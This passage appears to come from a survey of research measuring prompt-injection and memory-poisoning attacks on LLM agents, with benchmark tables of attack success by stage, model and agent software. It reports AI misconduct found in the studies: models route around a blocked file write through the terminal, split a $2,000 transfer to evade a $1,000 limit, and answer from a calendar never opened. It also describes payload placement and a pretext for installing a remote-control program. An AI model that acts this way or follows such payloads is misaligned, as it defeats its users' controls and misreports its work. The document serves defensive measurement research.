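Memory adds a storage stage before retrieval. After a session, the software around the agent may save facts, preferences or summaries, and in later sessions it retrieves the ones that seem relevant. In the furniture maker's case, the agent might record the "verification" address as a standing requirement of the supplier and use it weeks later, when the price list is no longer in its context. This requires the software to store and retrieve the payload, and the model to act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may ignore a retrieved memory or give more weight to other evidence.

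*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages. It linked AgentDojo tasks into sequences of sessions, put a payload into one tool result in the first session, and tracked it through five memory systems used by GPT-5.6 Luna. In the figures below, "stored" is a percentage of runs and includes fragments and paraphrases of the payload, while "retrieved" and "tasks affected" are percentages of all later tasks.

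| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 23 | 21 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 24 | 20 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 24 | 15 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 14 | 8 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 23 | 8 |

Knowing whether a system stores a poisoned payload is nearly useless for predicting how often the payload affects later tasks. Four systems stored it almost every time, but the share of later tasks affected ranged from 8% to 21%. Retrieval is a much better predictor, because in each system the agent acted on the payload about a quarter of the times it was retrieved.

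That pattern disappeared when Yang and colleagues tuned the payloads to each memory system. Letta then retrieved the payload in 72% of later tasks, compared with 93% for both A-MEM and Memora, but the agent acted on 64% of Letta's retrievals. As a result, the attack affected 46% of later tasks with Letta, the highest share among the five systems. In longer sequences that began with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, Letta still stored the payload in 96% of runs but retrieved it in only 8% of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it.

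The comparison also depends on whether failures are counted by task or by run. With the untuned payloads, Letta had about twice Graphiti's share of affected tasks. But at least one later task was affected in 25% of Graphiti's runs and 17% of Letta's, because Letta's failures were concentrated in a few runs. Which system is safer depends on whether one bad action is enough to cause the harm.

Storage can be the deciding stage when comparing models. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents to make assistants remember false facts about their users. For memories meant to affect an agent's actions, with a separate model deciding what to save, the storage rate ran from 5.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 82.5% for DeepSeek V4. The six models differed much less when a later request was on a related topic, with retrieval rates of 94–98% and agents acting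 on 60–89% of retrieved memories. Multiplying the three rates for Claude gives about 3%, and the reported end-to-end rates run from 3% to 66%. A stage's score can rank systems only if that stage is where they differ. A storage test would have identified the safest model in this group, but it could barely separate the memory systems in MemoryDojo.

Even a storage rate near 100% is weak evidence that false memories will affect replies on other topics. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it stored 99.8% of the false memories aimed at its conversational behaviour. In later conversations on unrelated topics, retrieval fell to 6%, and the memories had no effect on the replies even when they were included in the model's input.

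Some headline rates count only whether a malicious entry gets into memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an average "attack success rate" of 50.46% by this definition, and a separate rate of 41.05% for the entry's later influence on the agent.

### Payloads in trusted files

Coding agents often keep their memory in ordinary text files, some of which they load at the start of every session. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, with two models each. The researchers planted the payloads in the memory files directly, so their results don't include how often the agents would store them. In early trials, they tried to get the agents to write the payloads but did not readily succeed. An attacker would need another way to plant a payload, such as a shared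 configuration file that a user copies from a forum.

The attacker tried to make the agent add code that reads the user's private login key, install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities, or recommend a particular credit card, with ten trials per model for each goal. In a single session, Claude Opus 4.7 never added the key-reading code or recommended the card, but it installed the package in nine trials. GPT-5.5 also never added the code, but it installed the package in eight trials and recommended the card in all ten. With only ten trials, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 30%, and two runs of the same test on Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 80% and 60%.

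Gadgil and colleagues then ran sequences of three sessions and checked whether the payload was still in the files at the end. Its survival was a poor predictor of whether the model carried out the attack. Averaged over the three goals, the payload survived in 97% of Opus 4.7's sequences, the highest rate of the four models, but Opus carried out the attack in 27% of its test sessions. GPT-5.5 had a lower survival rate (73%) and a higher attack rate (47%). In the credit card test, Opus recognised the planted rule as a probable injection and ignored it, but usually asked the user whether to delete it rather than deleting it. This protects the current session but leaves the payload in files that a weaker model might use later.

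A successful attack in one session also affected the next session's results. Haiku's rate for the key-reading code rose from 60% to 100%, apparently because it found the code in a file it had written earlier. Its rate for the package fell from 80% to 10% because the package was already installed. That drop mostly reflects the attack's earlier success rather than resistance to it.

### Wrong answers and harmful actions

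Most RAG tests end with a text answer, which does harm only if somebody relies on it. In He's example, a wrong width for an escape stair matters once a designer uses it. The tone of the answers gives the reader little warning, because poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3. Checking only the number in an answer can also miss part of the problem. When He planted invented amendments to the rules, all 18 answers repeated them, and many of those answers still counted as correct because they contained the right number.

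An agent with tools can do damage even if no one reads its output, but it can also check what it has read. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) planted false write-ups in a library used by agents that solve security exercises. They counted an attack as successful when the agent's strategy depended on the false claim. When attacks failed, the agent had often retrieved the write-up and then rejected it. In one exercise, models from three developers all adopted the claim in a test without competing write-ups. In the full run, the agent retrieved the same write-up but rejected the claim after finding code in the exercise that contradicted it. In another exercise, the claim concerned outside software that the agent couldn't inspect, and the attack also worked in the full run. A test in which the model only has to answer from a poisoned document would miss this difference, and could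 overstate the danger when the agent can check the claim.

Harm can also occur in runs that count as failures. In the single-session *Bad Memory* trials, GPT-5.2 never installed the vulnerable package, so its attack success rate for that goal was zero. But it moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package, without treating the instruction as malicious. A run counted as a success with the key-reading code still falls short of theft, because the code prints the key when someone runs it but doesn't send it to the attacker.

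## Where do attacks stop between reaching the agent and doing harm?

In the retrieval and memory experiments, many attacks failed after the payload had already reached the model. An end-to-end success rate counts these failures the same way, whether the model ignored the instruction, stopped following it partway through, or proposed a call that a gate blocked. The cause matters for forecasting because a different model, task or attacker can remove one obstacle and leave the others in place. A few researchers have therefore recorded how far each attack got.

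### One token through four stages

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique token into every payload and searched the logs of each run for it. One scenario used two agents with a shared memory. Agent A reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to memory, then agent B reads the summary and emails a report. A payload is "exposed" when the token appears in a tool result, "persisted" when agent A writes it to memory, "relayed" when agent B reads it, and "executed" when it appears in an outgoing tool call. Wang ran this test in March 2026 with five models and no defences. The figures are percentages of runs:

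| Model (both agents) | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every unsuccessful attack failed when agent A wrote its summary. The persisted rate would have predicted the end-to-end rate exactly. Exposure had no predictive value because it was the same for all five models.

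Persistence and execution no longer matched in a smaller set of runs on 1 April, when agent A read the payload from a PDF. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the token always reached agent B, but agent B executed none of the three attacks that used visible text and one of the three that used invisible white text. When DeepSeek wrote the summary of the visible text instead, GPT-4o-mini executed all three attacks. Wang tentatively suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. If so, the token can survive paraphrasing that makes agent B less likely to execute the instruction, but three runs per condition are too few to confirm this.

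Wang also concludes that the Claude models filter payloads when they write to memory but not when they read from it. The evidence that they don't filter when reading is three runs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory and Claude Haiku executed two of the attacks. But in another scenario, where the payload was already in memory and the agent only had to read it, the two Claude models executed none of 40 attacks. It's also unclear whether Claude recognised anything malicious in the two-agent test, since a good summary of a web page may leave out a stray instruction simply because it is irrelevant.

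Across all four text scenarios, the execution rate was 53% for GPT-4o-mini, 25% for DeepSeek, 3% for GPT-5-mini and 0% for both Claude models. These averages depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. GPT-4o-mini executed every payload in three scenarios and none in the fourth, where the payload included an instruction for the agent to raise its own privileges first, so its 53% mostly reflects how many runs Wang gave each scenario.

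DeepSeek's 25% is just as uninformative, because the model executed 0 of 24 attacks when the payload was in memory from the start and 8 of 8 when it arrived in a tool result. This difference is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs, since the 95% intervals are 0–14% and 68–100%. Wang suggests that DeepSeek is more suspicious of stored memory than of live tool results. But in the two-agent test, DeepSeek read the payload from memory and executed it all eight times.

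All the scenarios used one type of task, summarising a document and emailing the result, and Wang set the models to their least random output, so repeated runs are weak evidence about other tasks or payloads. The counts are also inconsistent. The scenarios add up to 412 runs, but the overall results include 428, and Wang describes manually checking all 22 compromised text runs, although the results imply about 50.

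### Starting an attack and finishing it

Wang's attacker needed only one email, but many attacks on web agents take several steps. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, tested such attacks on working copies of GitLab, a software-development platform, and Reddit, a forum. The attacker could post and comment like any user but couldn't alter the rest of the site. In each case the user asked for something simple, such as an upvote, and the attacker used the payload to tell the agent that it first had to do something else, such as delete a project or change the account's email address.

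Evtimov and colleagues scored each of the 84 cases twice. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had begun to pursue the attacker's goal. A fixed rule then checked the final state of the website to see whether the attacker had achieved it. The results without an added defensive prompt were:

| Model and input | Attacks begun, of 84 | Attacks completed, of 84 | Completed as a share of begun |
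|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, page text | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4o, page text | 27 | 1 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshots | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| OpenAI o1, page text | 72 | 14 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 45 | 3 | 7% |

To find out where the other attacks stopped, the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user request and all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half of the runs, the agent's first action after reading the payload served the attacker. In some runs, the agent then returned to the user's task. In others, it clicked on irrelevant things while its written reasoning still referred to the attacker's goal. In one run, the agent followed a malicious link to the account settings, where the attacker wanted it to make the user's profile public. It lost track of this goal before making the change, then looked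 for the user's original task and couldn't find it.

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". In the furniture maker's case, the agent would look up the bank details for the attacker but fail to fill in the email form.

The rates at which attacks start and are completed can also rank payloads differently. Evtimov and colleagues placed the malicious instruction either in plain text on the page or inside a link's address. With o1, attacks using the link version started in 98% of cases and were completed in 10%, while those using plain text started in 74% and were completed in 24%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the link version started in 81% of cases and was never completed, while plain text started in 26% and was completed in 7%. A likely reason for Claude's result is that it worked from screenshots, which may have cut off the end of the address, including the instruction. With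 GPT-4o, the link version had the higher rate on both measures. Each version had only 42 cases per model, so the completion rates are based on few successes. Still, a developer who used the starting rate to choose which payloads to defend against could have chosen the wrong ones.

Later papers don't always distinguish between attacks begun and attacks completed. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) describes WASP as finding "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", but that range is for attacks begun. The range for attacks completed is 0–17%.

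### What happens as agents improve

On WASP, o1 began carrying out 86% of attacks but finished only 17% of all attacks. A more capable agent could finish many more of the attacks it begins just by making fewer mistakes, even if it were no easier to hijack.

The agents in WASP completed only 2–21% of a set of harder, legitimate tasks on the same two websites. But general ability doesn't fully explain how often they finished the attacks they began. GPT-4o, reading page text, completed 19% of those legitimate tasks, close to o1's 21%, yet it finished a much smaller share of the attacks it began. The software around the models may account for part of the difference. GPT-4o had only the current page in its context at each step, while o1 also had some earlier pages, which may have helped it keep track of its task. Having earlier pages wasn't enough on its own, though, since GPT-4o-mini ran on the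 same software as o1 and finished none of the 45 attacks it began.

More recent models show what can happen when incompetence no longer offers much protection. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, ran ten models on AgentDojo with seven fixed payload templates. The results before they added any defence include:

| Model | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
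|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 89% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 83% |

All four models could complete most of their users' tasks, but their attack success rates ranged from 0% to 83%. Greater capability can therefore widen the difference in attack success between models, because it helps an agent complete an attack only if the agent follows the payload.

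These results don't show how far the gap has closed on WASP. AgentDojo agents call tools directly, which is easier than clicking through a website, and AgentDojo's headline rate doesn't separate starting an attack from finishing it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* covers newer web agents and reports headline susceptibility rates of 13% for GPT-5 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1, but these rates don't separate the two either. *ANGLER* measures both and still found a threefold gap between the two for pop-ups in 2026.

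The completion rate is the better estimate of harm for an agent that a company runs today. If the company will soon replace the agent's model, the starting rate is a useful warning, because the new model may complete attacks that the old one started but didn't finish. Neither rate will necessarily hold for the new model, which may be better or worse at ignoring the payload.

### Which layer stopped the attack

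WASP can't show whether a gate would have stopped the attacks, because its agents mostly failed to carry them out even when nothing blocked them. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) aims to separate the model's decisions from blocks by the software around it. In this study, the attacker controls another agent, which sends the target agent a task over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The task is to install a small program under some pretext, such as repairing a maintenance script. Once running, the program takes commands from the attacker and sends back files without involving the target agent again.

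Han's method, GDA Measurement, places a gateway between the agent's software and the model. The gateway passes on every request and response and keeps a copy, so the record contains both what the software told the model and what the model tried to do. Each run then falls into one of four classes:

- **A:** The model refuses, or carries out only the harmless part of the task.
- **B:** The model starts on the malicious part and then stops of its own accord.
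- **C:** The model does everything the attacker asked, but a check in the agent's software blocks it.
- **D:** The attacker obtains sensitive information.

A conventional attack success rate counts only class D as a success and treats the other three classes as the same result. The gateway's record separates B from C. A run belongs in B if the model stops issuing malicious calls and the record shows no block, and in C if the record shows the complete set of malicious calls and a refusal from the software.

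Han tested three agents (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five Chinese models each, and attacked every combination 20 times with each of three procedures. Of the 900 attacks, 451 ended in class A, 124 in B, 82 in C and 243 in D. These counts supply the conditional rates that the chain rule calls for. The model went along with the attack at first in 449 of 900 runs, carried it through in 325 of those 449, and got past the software's checks in 243 of those 325:

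0.499 × 0.724 × 0.748 = 0.270, or 27%.

The last factor means that the agents' own checks failed to stop about 75% of the attacks that the model carried through. That figure includes second attempts. For example, when Hermes blocked the model from writing a file, the model often wrote it through the terminal instead. In class C, blocking the first call does not count if the gate lets its substitute through, and a benchmark that submits each harmful call to the gate only once would not detect this failure.

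The totals for each agent, in percent of its 300 runs, show why a score for the model alone can mislead:

| Agent | Model refused (A) | Stopped later (B or C) | Attack succeeded (D) | Success if not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69 | 19 | 12 | 39 |
| OpenClaw | 35 | 41 | 24 | 37 |
| Claude Code | 46 | 9 | 45 | 83 |

OpenClaw refused attacks least often of the three agents, but attacks succeeded most often against Claude Code, at nearly twice the rate for OpenClaw. All three agents used the same five models, so the differences come from the software around them. Han did not test Anthropic's own models as targets, so the Claude Code figures don't describe them.

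Individual combinations of model and agent varied even more. The script-repair attack succeeded against kimi-k2.7-code 100% of the time in Claude Code, 35% in Hermes and 0% in OpenClaw. The model never refused in OpenClaw, where the software's checks stopped the attack. When an attack tried to plant a malicious tool, deepseek-v4-pro refused every time in Hermes, but the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in the other two agents. A refusal rate measured on either model alone would describe at most one of these agents well.

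The class also doesn't always identify why an attack stopped, and finding out takes an experiment. Hermes adds a notice to messages from other agents, warning the model that they are untrusted and telling it not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. When Han replaced the notice with a neutral one, the attack success rate for deepseek-v4-pro rose from 0% to 60% in 20 runs. The original refusals counted as class A, meaning that the model itself stopped the attack, although most of them evidently depended on the notice, which the agent's software had supplied.

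The classification looks fairly reliable. A language-model judge classified every run twice from the records. The two classifications matched on 90% of runs, and a person settled the rest. On 90 runs that people had also labelled, the judge was right about 94% of the time, and most of the difficulty was in telling B from C. The percentage of runs in each class is less useful as a forecast, because Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes and gave the attacker a valid login to the target agent.

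### Attacks that the agent never met

Han's attacker delivered the payload directly to the agent. In many other tests, the payload is in the result of a tool that the agent may never call, and a run without that call still counts as a failed attack.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured how much this matters. Each of 20 scenarios had a planned sequence of three tools, for example searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. Rashidi placed the payload in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result and counted how many tool calls the agent made. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

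| Payload in tool result | Followed | Resisted | Not reached | Followed, as a share of reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The attack success rate fell from 60% to 20% when the payload moved from the first result to the second, mainly because the agent reached far fewer payloads. It still followed more than half of those it reached, so it had barely become more resistant. In one scenario, a user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week, and the agent answered from the calendar without opening the contact list, which held the payload.

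The zeros for the fourth and fifth positions are largely due to the test's design, since no scenario needed more than three tools. Only five runs reached those positions. A longer task would make later payloads reachable, and so could an attacker who knew which file the agent usually opens first. If the furniture maker's clerk asked the agent to compare all suppliers' terms instead of checking one supplier's, the agent would have to open more documents, and the risk would rise even if the model and the attack stayed the same.

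Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of 0% at every payload position, but this may partly reflect how often the model did not use its tools. It made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 trials with the payload in the first tool result, and in 9 of 20 trials without an attack. In the calendar scenario, it told the user about the week's meetings "based on the calendar information I have" without having opened the calendar. In all four trials that involved deleting data, it made no tool calls and instead declined the task, said it lacked permission or suggested that the user do it manually.

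That leaves 11 trials as evidence of resistance to a payload in the first result. Zero successes in 11 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, compared with 16% for zero in 20. The agent may have met the payload in fewer than 11 trials, because Rashidi inferred this from the number of tool calls, and agents sometimes called the tools out of order.

An agent can also fail to read the payload for more mundane reasons. In Wang's PDF tests, GPT-5-mini never called the tool that reads PDFs, possibly because of an incompatibility in how the test described the tool, so the model was never exposed to an attack and never completed a user's task. Wang reported the problem and left the model out of the PDF analysis, but an automated leaderboard could have listed it as perfectly secure.

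A test can also miss attacks by ending too early. In Wang's text tests, GPT-4o-mini usually made the attacker's call immediately after reading the payload, but DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's task first and carried out the attack up to 12 steps after exposure. Stopping each run when the user's task was complete would have counted those later attacks as failures.

Reporting the exposure rate alongside the success rate helps reveal such cases. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) reports both in a testbed for web agents. For credential theft, it also records partial leaks, in which the attacker gets only a username or only a password. Readers can use the exposure rate to calculate success per exposed run as well as per run. Success per run is the right figure for predicting harm on a fixed set of tasks, but success per exposed run is a better guide to what would happen if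 the tasks or the attacker's placement changed.

A model exposed to a payload still may not be able to read and use it. This matters especially for *Render Before Reading*, whose defence turns the text of documents and tool results into images before the model sees them. The defence assumes that models have learned to follow instructions mainly from text and will treat writing in an image as something to describe. But the attack would also fail if the model couldn't read the image, and then the model couldn't do its task either.

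When Zhang and colleagues gave six models a single instruction in an image with no competing text, the models followed it almost every time, so they could both read it and act on it. When GPT-5.4 mini answered questions about documents containing payloads, the defence cut the attack success rate from 75% to 0%. The model still answered every question correctly, so it had evidently read the documents without acting on the payloads. The AgentDojo results are less clear for some models. With Grok 4.3, attack success fell by 8.5 percentage points, from 32.3% to 23.8%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell by 14.4 points. Some of those attacks may have failed only because the agent had become worse at completing tasks.

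## Does what a model says predict what it does with tools?

Han needed a working agent to find out where attacks stopped. A much simpler test gives the model an attack as text, without tools, and scores its written reply. In the furniture maker's case, the model would pass if it warned the clerk about the price list and fail if it agreed to email the bank details. This test could help a security team predict which attacks will work on its agent, or choose the model that will make the safest agent.

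### Three scores for the same attacks

*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 synthetic attacks in six groups of 100. In three groups, malicious instructions come from the user, a document or a tool result. The other three are designed to plant false memories, extract protected information, or exploit a vague request that invites an unsafe guess. The researchers ran every attack on five models with four system prompts, making 12,000 combinations. One prompt had no added security policy, one had short reminders before and after the user's content, one had layered rules on conflicting instructions, memory, protected data and tool use, and one had a much longer set of rules.

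In the text test, the system prompt describes the agent's tools but the model cannot call them. GPT-5.4 judges whether the reply goes along with the attacker's goal. An audit checks every failed reply for evidence of harm, such as a secret, a commitment to a specific unsafe action or an endorsement of a poisoned memory. In a separate sandbox test, the model has working tools for simulated files, email, databases and memory, and fixed rules check whether the model made a harmful change.

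Without a security policy, 28% of the 3,000 replies were text failures, 17% also contained evidence of harm, and 4% of the sandbox runs ended in a harmful change. The drop from one score to the next varies by model. The audit found evidence of harm in 40 of GPT-5.5's 143 text failures and in 120 of GLM-5.1's 165.

### Predicting the individual attack

Matching the text and sandbox results for all 12,000 combinations gives this table:

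| Text test | Sandbox harm | No sandbox harm | Share with sandbox harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 56 | 1,778 | 3.1% |
| Passed | 291 | 9,875 | 2.9% |

The text result barely predicted which attacks would do harm. There were 56 combinations with both a text failure and sandbox harm, and about 53 would be expected if the two tests were unrelated. Screening with the text test would have flagged 15% of the combinations and caught 16% of the harms, about the same share as flagging that many at random.

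Pooling five models and four policies could hide a relationship that holds within each model. Tian and colleagues do not cross-tabulate the two tests by model, but their appendix gives each model's text and sandbox rates, from which we can estimate how many attacks would fail both tests by chance. Without a policy, Kimi K2.5 had 265 text failures and 68 sandbox harms among its 600 attacks, so we would expect about 30 attacks to do both (265 × 68 / 600). Across all five models, the expected total is 45, slightly more than the 41 observed. Differences between the models are enough to explain why text failures without a policy had a slightly higher harm rate than passes (4.9% against 3.8%).

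Across all 20 pairs of model and policy, 56 combinations had both outcomes, compared with about 74 expected by chance. So for a given model and policy, a text failure was, if anything, associated with slightly lower risk in the sandbox. Every pair used the same 600 attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of this shortfall is due to chance.

One likely reason is that different kinds of attack do well on the two tests. Without a policy, attempts to plant memories or extract information produced 544 of the 840 text failures. About half of the extraction attacks are questions about how the assistant works or what its policies are. A candid answer can fail the text test, but the sandbox rules detect things like sent emails and changed files. The researchers drew a sample of 240 results for human review, favouring cases where the tests disagreed. In 27 of these, the model passed the text test but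 caused harm in the sandbox. Malicious instructions, which make up three of the attack groups, accounted for 24 of the 27, and extraction attacks for none.

Mistakes by the judge are unlikely to be the main explanation. A second model agreed with GPT-5.4's labels on 96% of a separate set of replies, and human reviewers agreed with them on 90% of the 240-result sample.

### Choosing a model or a policy

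The text test did better at comparing models, at least without an added policy:

| Model | Text failure, no policy | Sandbox harm, no policy | Text failure, layered policy | Sandbox harm, layered policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 2.2% | 10.8% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.5% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
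| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 6.5% |

Without a policy, Claude Opus 4.7 was the safest model on both tests and Kimi K2.5 the least safe. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.6, but two random rankings of five models would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. A buyer relying on the text test would have misjudged Qwen3.6-Plus, which had the second-highest text failure rate but the second-lowest rate of sandbox harm.

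With the layered policy, τ fell to 0.2, mainly because of GLM-5.1. Its text failures dropped from 165 to 13, but its sandbox harms dropped only from 30 to 26. With the long policy, GLM-5.1 had the lowest text failure rate (2.8%) and the highest sandbox harm rate (4.5%) of the five models.

The text results correctly predicted that some policy would be better than none. The short policy cut text failures from 840 to 445 and sandbox harms from 124 to 76, a fall too large to put down to chance. Replacing the short policy with the layered one cut text failures further, to 272, but left sandbox harms at 76. A developer who tuned the prompt on text failures alone would have seen a 39% improvement with no reduction in harmful changes. The audit results were not enough to choose between the layered and long policies either. The long policy had more replies with evidence of harm, 160 against 119,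 but slightly fewer sandbox harms, 71 against 76.

### What a cleaner comparison would hold fixed

In 291 cases, the judge passed a model's text response but the model caused harm in the sandbox. These should not be counted as mistakes by the judge. Tian and colleagues caution that the two tests used separate model calls, with different prompts, tools and permissions. The researchers also kept each attack's goal but rebuilt its details around objects in the sandbox. The change in wording might therefore explain why a model acted differently, even if access to tools had no effect.

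A cleaner design would vary only whether the model could call tools, keeping the attack, the system prompt and the rest of the context the same. It would score the replies in both conditions by the same rules, and score the tool calls separately. It would also repeat the sandbox test with small changes in wording. When only about 3% of runs end in harm, one sandbox run may poorly predict even another sandbox run, and no text test could be expected to do much better.

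Another option is to score the words and the tool calls from a single run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, did this with six models in settings such as a pharmaceutical company and a law office. They counted the runs in which the model made a forbidden tool call but its final reply refused the request and contained no planted personal data. Someone who read only the final reply would have recorded these runs as safe. Even when the system prompt told models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, they found 219 such runs, out of about 4,500 attack runs with that prompt in the design, and at least one in each of the six models.

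The researchers scored the reply that came after all the tool calls had finished, so in some of the 219 cases the model may have fetched the data and then declined to share it. Declining would keep the data from the person asking, but it would not undo a call that had already exported a document.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Most other studies that compare a model's words with its actions cover misuse, in which the user makes the harmful request, rather than hijacking by an outsider. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and versions for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to mark a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or left out a required approval. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other rates.

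| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |

In *SafeClawBench*, the text test was useless for predicting individual attacks but somewhat useful for comparing models. These results show the opposite pattern. Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat, although the difference for Command R is small enough to be chance. But the models' ranking by chat refusals did not predict their ranking by unsafe calls (τ = 0). Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen made unsafe calls on 54% of all harmful requests and Llama on 29%.

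Some of the difference between models comes from how readily they use tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of the legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rate of unsafe calls partly reflects low utility.

Gupta and colleagues point out that the wording changed along with the access to tools, because only the tool versions named particular tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated some of these changes in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They kept the text of harmful requests from AgentHarm the same and changed the surrounding instructions in steps. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in ordinary chat and 96% with a system prompt describing the model as an agent. The refusal rate fell to 40% when the tools were visible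 to the model but it was told to answer in prose, and to 10% when it was told to act. For Gemma 4 12B, the rates in the same four conditions were 94%, 94%, 85% and 78%.

All eight models refused less often with tools, by 16 to 84 percentage points. The agent-style prompt made little difference by itself, and much of the drop came when the tools became visible. The scoring also changed at that step, from a language model that judged the reply to a program that looked for the harmful tool call. The program doesn't count a harmful answer in prose as compliance, so the change in scoring probably reduced the measured drop rather than adding to it.

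The models' rankings in chat and with tools agreed only weakly (τ = 0.2). Seven of the eight models refused between 89% and 100% of the requests in chat, so their chat scores were too similar to help predict which would act safely with tools. Wang, Han and colleagues found a much stronger link between AgentHarm and a text-only jailbreak test, perhaps because the jailbreak test was harder and separated models better.

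Tool access can also change how a model treats ordinary requests. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments. In one example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with tools it sent two payments of $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in its text-only replies. With tools, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed.

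### Why refusals weaken

The models still seem to encode whether a request is harmful when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations during chat to separate harmful from benign requests. When tools were available, it still scored 0.76 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at the same level of this internal signal, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat.

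Gupta and colleagues restored a related signal, one associated with refusal, to its level in chat. In four of the five models, this prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model stop calling tools rather than make safer calls. In Gemma, it prevented 90%, almost entirely by stopping tool calls.

Training a model on written refusals can reduce its harmful tool calls, but sometimes it reduces legitimate ones too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals. In three cases, this reduced harmful tool calls without reducing the legitimate ones in the test. With Llama 3.2 3B, it reduced both. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may not be stable.

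### When the outcome is still a written answer

The chat score predicts results better when tools are available but the test still scores the written answer. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept both images and text. A typical request paired a picture of a pickpocket with the question "How can I do this?" The tools could label the picture, zoom in, read any text in it or run code on it.

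Every model refused less often with tools than without them on all three benchmarks. The average rate of failing to refuse rose from 32% to 38%, with increases ranging from 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 13 for GLM-5V-Turbo. But chat scores still predicted the models' ranking well, with a τ of 0.85 between average failure rates with and without tools.

The information from the tools was probably not the main cause of the increase. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture barely changed the failure rate (34.2% against 34.0%). A shorter prompt didn't remove the effect either. Google's own image-analysis agent failed 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the same model without the agent.

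Takehi and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the harmful request as tool results accumulate. Failures were more common in runs with more tool calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that refuses has little need to call tools. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which repeating the request and picture just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%.

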